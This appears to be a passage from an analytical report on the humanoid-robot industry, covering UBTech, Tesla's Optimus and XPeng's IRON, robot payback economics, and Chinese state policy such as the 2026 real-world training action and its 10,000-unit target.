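Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president, told an interviewer that the industry would move from customer pilots to self-sustaining business models in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The production lines at Longcheer and Joyson fit this forecast, but AgiBot would need to show repeat orders from factories to prove it.

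### UBTech and the cost of a factory robot

UBTech has chosen the hardest market, factory work. 廖 reports that groups of its Walker S robots have moved, sorted, assembled and checked parts in factory trials, some of them at electric-car plants. According to the same article, UBTech's annual results show 1,079 sales of full-size humanoid products and services in 2025, with revenue of about 820 million yuan. That is roughly 760,000 yuan per robot, although the figure includes services.

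UBTech has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series to 5,000 robots, from 2,000 to 3,000. Counterpoint puts the company's share of first-half shipments at 4.4%, or about 970 humanoids of all kinds. To meet the target, UBTech would have to ship at least 4,000 Walker S robots in the second half, more than four times as many. Its factory capacity was above 6,000 a year at the end of 2025, so the target depends more on customers than on production.

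UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". He did not publish a test with the remark, and efficiency must vary greatly between tasks such as carrying boxes and fitting cables. But he sells these robots, so he had no reason to understate their efficiency.

MERICS cites a calculation by the brokerage Guotai Securities that shows why efficiency matters so much. It assumes that a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and that a factory owner wants the robot to pay for itself within two years:

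justified price = yearly labour cost × robot's efficiency × payback period

If the robot works as well as a person, the justified price is 80,000 × 1 × 2 = 160,000 yuan. At half a person's efficiency, it falls to 80,000 yuan. Humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, according to MERICS, so one would take roughly four to six years to pay for itself at full efficiency and 7.5 to 12.5 years at half. By IDC's figures, the average humanoid shipped in the first half of 2026 brought in only about $30,000, or 200,000 yuan, but that average includes many small robots not bought for factory work.

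The calculation leaves out several factors, of which working hours favour robots most. A robot half as efficient as a person can match a single-shift worker's daily output by working two shifts, which brings the justified price back up to 160,000 yuan. Higher wages outside China would raise it further. AgiBot wants more than 30% of its 2026 sales to come from abroad, where customers may find a humanoid worth buying at a price that a Chinese factory would refuse.

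Repairs and supervision lengthen the payback period. Suppose the half-efficient robot costs 160,000 yuan and works two shifts, repairs cost a tenth of its price each year, and one employee on each shift watches ten robots. The robot saves 80,000 yuan a year in wages, but repairs cost 16,000 and its share of the supervisors' wages another 16,000. The remaining 48,000 yuan a year would pay for the robot in three years and four months, provided it lasts that long. These repair and supervision costs are illustrative, but neither is likely to be zero.

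XPeng has promised a car-like price for IRON, which could fall on either side of the 160,000-yuan threshold. A robot priced like a MONA M03 might meet it, while one priced like a G9L would not, even if it worked as efficiently as a human. IRON's claimed 19.6 working hours a day would be useful in a factory that runs at night, but much less useful in a showroom that closes in the evening.

### Tesla: large production plans and difficult hands

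Tesla raised Optimus production roughly tenfold within a few months, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites that report's figures of a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

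At 300 a week, Tesla would build 7,800 robots in half a year, more than Unitree shipped in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint's full-year forecast implies about 28,000 shipments worldwide in the second half, so China's share would no longer be near 97% if Tesla's output were counted. But Tesla uses most of these robots for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work under supervision on tasks that engineers programmed individually, and they cannot apply what they have learned to new tasks or settings.

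Tesla has also had trouble with fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that cannot maintain quality at volume. On the company's earnings call on 21 October, Elon Musk explained that the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and that a robot's skin does not heal. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk expected deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, once Tesla had dealt with the robot's hands, durability and AI. Tesla's quarterly report described the first production-quality Optimus robots but gave no figures for output, orders or revenue, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

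At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he now expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) and the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026) both give this date. Some reports give the wrong year. The text of 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026), for example, gives the fourth quarter of 2026, although its headline says next year. It also has Tesla's AI5 chip entering production in the second quarter of 2026, which had already passed, when the correct year for both is 2027.

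Musk also said that no direct rival could yet make humanoids at scale, according to 量子位's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (2026). That is hard to accept, because AgiBot made 5,000 robots in under three months, unless he meant only robots as complex as Optimus. By his figures, a million Optimus robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, compact gears that slow a motor down and increase its turning force. That is about six times current world production, which would supply fewer than 170,000 Optimus robots a year. XPeng wants to make a million robots a year by 2030 and would face a similar shortage if IRON's joints need the same kind of gear.

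### Where XPeng may gain and where it trails

XPeng's clearest advantage over its Chinese rivals is its chips. Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a module that runs AI models inside a robot, and MERICS considers this dependence a risk for the whole Chinese industry. American export controls have focused on chips for training models in data centres. Jetson modules are less suited to training because they have relatively little memory bandwidth and cannot be linked together, but Washington could restrict them as they become more powerful. IRON's on-board Turing chips would protect XPeng from such a restriction, but only partly, because XPeng designs the chips and has no factory to make them.

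XPeng's experience with cars is a less certain advantage. XPeng can reuse car parts and driving software in IRON, but Tesla can do the same with Optimus, has more money and more cars on the road, and is still struggling with hands and gears. Musk says that Tesla has to design most Optimus parts from scratch. Tesla's difficulties suggest that experience with cars helps much more with a robot's body and navigation than with its hands.

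XPeng's stores could help more, because the company can use its first robots there without having to persuade a customer, and its own staff can record every failure. Counterpoint estimates that service and guidance already accounted for about 19% of shipments in the first half of 2026, or some 4,200 robots. One IRON in each of XPeng's roughly 1,300 outlets would equal almost a third of that. However, an order from XPeng's own sales department does not show that another retailer would pay for the robot.

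XPeng is behind on every other measure that can be counted. AgiBot and Unitree have each delivered thousands of robots to customers, and UBTech has sold more than a thousand. XPeng's lack of data from working robots may matter more than its lower sales. Tesla, which cannot collect robot data from its cars, plans to have between 10,000 and 20,000 Optimus robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. With one robot per store, XPeng would have about a tenth as many, and they would mostly practise talking to visitors, although IRON most needs to improve at using its hands.

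## What Chinese government policy provides and demands

The Chinese state creates part of the demand for humanoids. Government data-collection centres buy them, cities subsidise their makers, and since June 2026 state enterprises have had to find uses for the robots. The central government pays for little of this directly. Central leaders name an industry as a priority, a ministry sets targets with deadlines, and provinces, cities and state enterprises then have to provide the money and the workplaces.

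### From the national plan to the city plan

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the main ministry for robotics. In its 2023 guidance, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, it predicted that humanoids could become the next "disruptive product" after computers, smartphones and electric cars. It wanted batch production and demonstrations in real settings by 2025, then large-scale growth and a secure supply chain by 2027. Chinese makers met the production goal by shipping thousands of robots in 2025.

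The government's annual work report in March 2025 presented embodied AI as a new engine of growth, according to CGTN's *From trial to scale* (2026). That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy and public services. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* lists embodied AI among the six top-priority future industries of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030).

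These documents mainly set out what local officials should favour. Shanghai Municipality (2025) cites AI Plus in the opening lines of its embodied-AI plan. By 2027 the city wants 100 leading companies, 100 applications, 100 competitive products and an industry worth more than 50 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025). Beijing's targets for the same year, in 北京市科学技术委员会's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, are at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products and 100 large-scale applications, with total output above 10,000 robots. Such targets encourage each city to develop its own robot makers, even where another city already has similar companies.

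### Funds and subsidies

The largest source of funding is the national venture capital guidance fund. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced it in March 2025 and launched it that December. The government expects it to draw in nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over 20 years for embodied AI and many other technologies. It has three regional funds, including one for the area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Their managers are meant to concentrate on young companies valued at under 500 million yuan, but investors have valued XPeng's robot subsidiary at more than 80 times that amount.

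Local subsidies are smaller and more specific. Shanghai's Minhang district offers to pay up to 30% of some costs (Minhang economic commission, 2026), and Beijing's economy and information technology bureau gives awards for the first real use of a new robot.

| Measure | Most a company can receive | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Minhang: developing core components | 30% of research spending, up to 30 million yuan | The company owns the intellectual property and has begun selling the product |
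| Minhang: computing | 30% of the cost, up to 5 million yuan a year | The company uses the computing for major innovation in embodied AI |
| Beijing: first use of one robot product | Its full production and trial cost, up to 500,000 yuan | An accredited laboratory has tested it; maker and user are largely independent of each other |
| Beijing: first use of a system of robots | The price of the robots, up to 1 million yuan | The system combines at least two kinds of robot |

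Beijing also limits each company to 2 million yuan a year. To collect Minhang's maximum for components, a company must first spend 100 million yuan. Receiving 30 million yuan could matter a great deal to a start-up making motors for robot joints, but it is only 1% of what XPeng spends on robot research in a year.

Beijing's independence rule is well designed because it prevents a company from collecting the award by selling robots to itself. Neither the maker nor the user may own more than 20% of the other, and they cannot have the same controlling owner. XPeng's plan to put IRON in its own stores would not qualify under this rule.

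### Training centres and standards

Local governments and companies have also built shared training centres, which the Chinese press calls "robot schools". *超70家启用，“机器人学校”正加速落地* (黄, 孟 and 杨, 2026) describes operators using remote control to make robots repeatedly pick up water bottles or put plates in a microwave. In the same centres, people in motion-capture gear fold clothes and make beds. The equipment records the path and force of each movement and whether the attempt succeeded. Staff clean and label the recordings, and developers train the next version of a model on them.

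More than 70 centres were open by the end of June 2026, eight of them in Guangdong, XPeng's home province. Another 46 were under construction or planned, and 86% of the open ones included industrial manufacturing among their applications, according to TechNode.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote a report on these centres with a Shanghai robotics company and a testing laboratory. *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026) lists serious weaknesses: duplicated tasks, low data output, too little variety and sharing, and no lasting business model. Most centres get their income mainly from selling data, and 黄 and colleagues report that sales alone hardly cover the investment. If centres in different cities record the same few factory tasks, later recordings add much less to a model than early ones.

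Standards could make training data easier to share. MIIT has a technical committee for humanoid and embodied-AI standards, and an industry standard for judging the quality of training data took effect on 1 November 2026. CAICT drafted that standard with more than 40 other organisations.

### The real-world training action of June 2026

The most demanding policy is a joint programme of MIIT and SASAC, the State Council body that supervises China's centrally owned enterprises. Their notice on the "real-world training action", made public on 9 June 2026, covers Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. Each of these ten provinces and cities must choose at least 20 real workplaces, spread over at least two of three fields: industry, services and specialised work such as emergency rescue. Each participating central enterprise must choose at least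 ten workplaces. By the end of 2026, the two bodies want to have more than 100 valuable applications, and to have robots operating regularly at a number of typical sites. MIIT, in its explanation of the action, calls this a change from "kung-fu mode" to "work mode".

A site can be as small as one workstation on a production line. Its owner forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider. Component suppliers, software developers and researchers usually join too. The owner makes the workplace available, changes it as little as possible, supplies data on the job and sets numerical goals. The maker adapts its robot to the job, and the partners agree beforehand who owns the results. The owner, or a third party it hires, then measures how often the robot succeeds, how much it improves efficiency, and whether it is safe and worth its cost. Once a robot passes, the province or enterprise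 should use it at similar sites, on the principle "verify one, deploy a batch".

The official work-plan form includes a sample entry for a factory that tests battery packs, where workers risk an electric arc when they plug in connectors carrying several hundred volts. A robot should take over the task, identify plugs and sockets with at least 98% accuracy, position the connector to within half a millimetre, finish each cycle in 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. The sample plan is for ten robots.

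At 15 seconds a cycle, a robot makes 240 attempts an hour, or 1,920 in an eight-hour shift. Even a 99% success rate leaves about 19 failures per robot per shift, or about 190 for ten robots, and someone has to deal with each of them.

The 99% figure applies only to the sample. Each owner sets its own pass mark, and outside testers are optional. A state enterprise that has to fill ten sites before a November deadline has a reason to choose easy jobs and lenient tests.

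MIIT and SASAC also encourage leasing and pay-per-use, under the name "humanoid robot as a service". These arrangements move risk from the customer to the maker. If a worker costs 320 yuan a shift (80,000 yuan a year over 250 shifts) and makes the same 1,920 connections, each connection costs about 0.17 yuan in wages. A maker that charges this price for every success would earn about 317 yuan a shift at 99% reliability and 256 yuan at 80%, while still paying for repairs. Pay-per-use gives makers a reason to improve reliability, but it favours those with enough capital to own the robots and wait for the income.

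The safety demands include collision detection, limits on force, emergency braking and a "black box", which records what the robot sensed and did so that investigators can look for the cause of an accident. Such a record could have helped to explain IRON's fall in Shenzhen. MIIT and SASAC also want better tracking of each robot through an identity record, and they ask provinces to explore robot insurance. They leave numerical limits, such as the maximum force, to standards and individual sites.

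The notice contains no central budget. Provinces and state enterprises must find the money through special funds and awards, while MIIT and SASAC promise the best performers favourable treatment in later policies and projects. Shanghai, for example, passes the task on through an application form that requires applicants to describe the job, estimate the total investment, name the source of the money and commit to measurable results.

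### What the 10,000 target means

English-language reports often describe the action as a plan to deploy 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. Examples include Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) and Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026). Even Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, describes it this way in *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

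The Chinese text reads 带动形成万台级规模落地能力, literally "to help form deployment capability on the scale of ten thousand units". The target is therefore the capacity to deploy robots, which China could reach with far fewer than 10,000 at work. China Policy translates the phrase correctly. The target is easy to misread, because CAICT's Wei Kai himself spoke of a ten-thousand-unit deployment "task" that would quickly bring in orders, as the newspaper Economic Information Daily (2026) reported.

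The sites could reach 10,000 robots only with wide participation. At ten robots per site, as in the sample, the ten provinces' minimum of 200 sites would hold 2,000. The other 8,000 would need 800 more sites, or ten sites from each of 80 of the roughly one hundred enterprises that SASAC supervises. The form also counts four-legged robots towards deployment totals, so the 10,000 could include robots that are not humanoids.

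Building that many robots is no longer difficult. Chinese makers shipped well over 10,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but Counterpoint estimates that factories and warehouses worldwide took only about 4,000. Putting a robot into regular work is harder than shipping it, because it has to succeed thousands of times a week without costing more than it saves.

### Results by early December

Provinces and state enterprises had to submit final reports by 30 November 2026. MIIT and SASAC do not appear to have published any overall results in the first days of December. They have promised to evaluate the action as a whole, but the notice provides for publicizing only outstanding cases, which would reveal little about the sites where robots failed.

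Guangdong offers the best available indication. *“十骏”集结、千机进厂* (2026), in the provincial Communist Party newspaper Nanfang Daily, reported in mid-November that more than 2,000 humanoids were working in the province's manufacturing companies, on jobs such as assembly and carrying. It expected more than 3,000 by the end of the year, compared with an annual output of more than 30,000 embodied-AI robots of all kinds. If these figures are right, Guangdong alone has a large share of the world's factory humanoids. However, the figures include robots outside the action as well as those in it, and they do not measure the robots' success rates or show how many people supervise them.

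### The argument over state support

Supporters argue that the market has a chicken-and-egg problem. Trivium China points out that humanoids need experience in the field to improve, but few customers want to be the test case. State enterprises can be the first customers. Shared sites also spread the cost of training data. Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robotics start-up in Hangzhou, told Huang and colleagues that the data for a single application used to cost around 10 million yuan.

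Trivium suggests that humanoids could follow China's electric cars, which had state support before they overtook foreign competitors, but the comparison is only partly convincing. Early electric cars could already carry people, and subsidies made them affordable. Many humanoids cannot yet do their job at any price, so state purchases help only if they lead to better robots. This is a good reason to prefer deployments at working sites with measured results over more orders for robots that perform dances.

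China's ageing population is the longer-term argument for robots. About 310 million people, 22% of the population, were 60 or older at the end of 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics, and factories will have fewer young workers to hire. The action also targets elderly care, but dangerous tasks like the battery test are a stronger case for now, because a robot can be useful there even if it is slower than a person.

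In the best-known warning about the sector, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said on 27 November 2025 that it had to balance speed against the risk of a bubble. China had more than 150 humanoid makers, she said, over half of them start-ups or entrants from other industries (XPeng, a carmaker, is one of the latter). She welcomed the innovation but feared that a rush of similar products would leave less room for research.

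Sales figures support her concern. 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics-industry newspaper, put Chinese shipments in 2025 at about 14,400. Nine companies accounted for about 14,300 of these, which, even allowing for rounding, leaves at most a few hundred robots for more than 130 other makers. The newspaper valued the world market that year at 2.88 billion yuan, slightly less than XPeng alone is spending on robot research in 2026. Companies with similar products and few customers tend to cut prices, and a price war would leave them even less money for hands and software.

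State purchases can hide this problem for a while. If an enterprise leases ten robots to fill its quota, the maker records ten sales whether or not the robots are useful. The test of economic value should prevent this, but only if owners apply it strictly.

Officials have answered some of these criticisms. Li promised rules for entering and leaving the industry, as well as more sharing of technology and test facilities. MIIT and SASAC told provinces not to crowd into the same kinds of site, and their form counts near-identical sites as one. They also require an exit route for fast-changing applications. The measures are sensible, but CAICT's findings nine months after Li's warning suggest that nobody has applied them to the training centres with much effect.

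The effect on jobs is harder to judge. Zheng Gongcheng, a Renmin University professor and national legislator, warned in 2025 that robots and AI would affect about 70% of Chinese manufacturing and reduce social-security contributions. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the AI company iFlytek, proposed insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Liang Liang, an official at Beijing's economic development zone, replied that robots would raise productivity and take on dangerous work rather than replace people. The official sample entry partly supports him because it concerns a real hazard, but its stated aim is "unmanned operation". A few thousand slow robots cannot displace many of China's more than 100 million manufacturing workers, but robots could displace many more if the policy succeeds.

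### What reaches XPeng

Guangdong has to provide at least 20 sites, support them with money or awards, and report on the results. It can nominate up to ten projects as models for the country, and it may count sites that its companies run in other provinces. XPeng could join as a robot maker. Its stores might also qualify as sites, since retail is one of the listed fields and site owners do not have to be state enterprises.

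There is no known subsidy, pilot site or consortium that names XPeng or IRON. Some may exist, because provinces send their work plans to MIIT and SASAC and do not have to publish them, but the general policy does not prove that XPeng has received anything. Nanfang Daily names XPeng among Guangdong's "ten steeds", a group of leading embodied-AI companies that also includes UBTech, the appliance maker Midea and the phone maker Honor. This is official recognition, but no known grant comes with it.

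XPeng's closest documented link to the state sector is the inspection trial at Baosteel that it announced in November 2025. Baosteel belongs to China Baowu, which SASAC supervises, and inspection is one of the action's target fields. But XPeng announced the trial seven months before the action began, and nothing public shows that Baowu has since made the trial one of its sites for the action.
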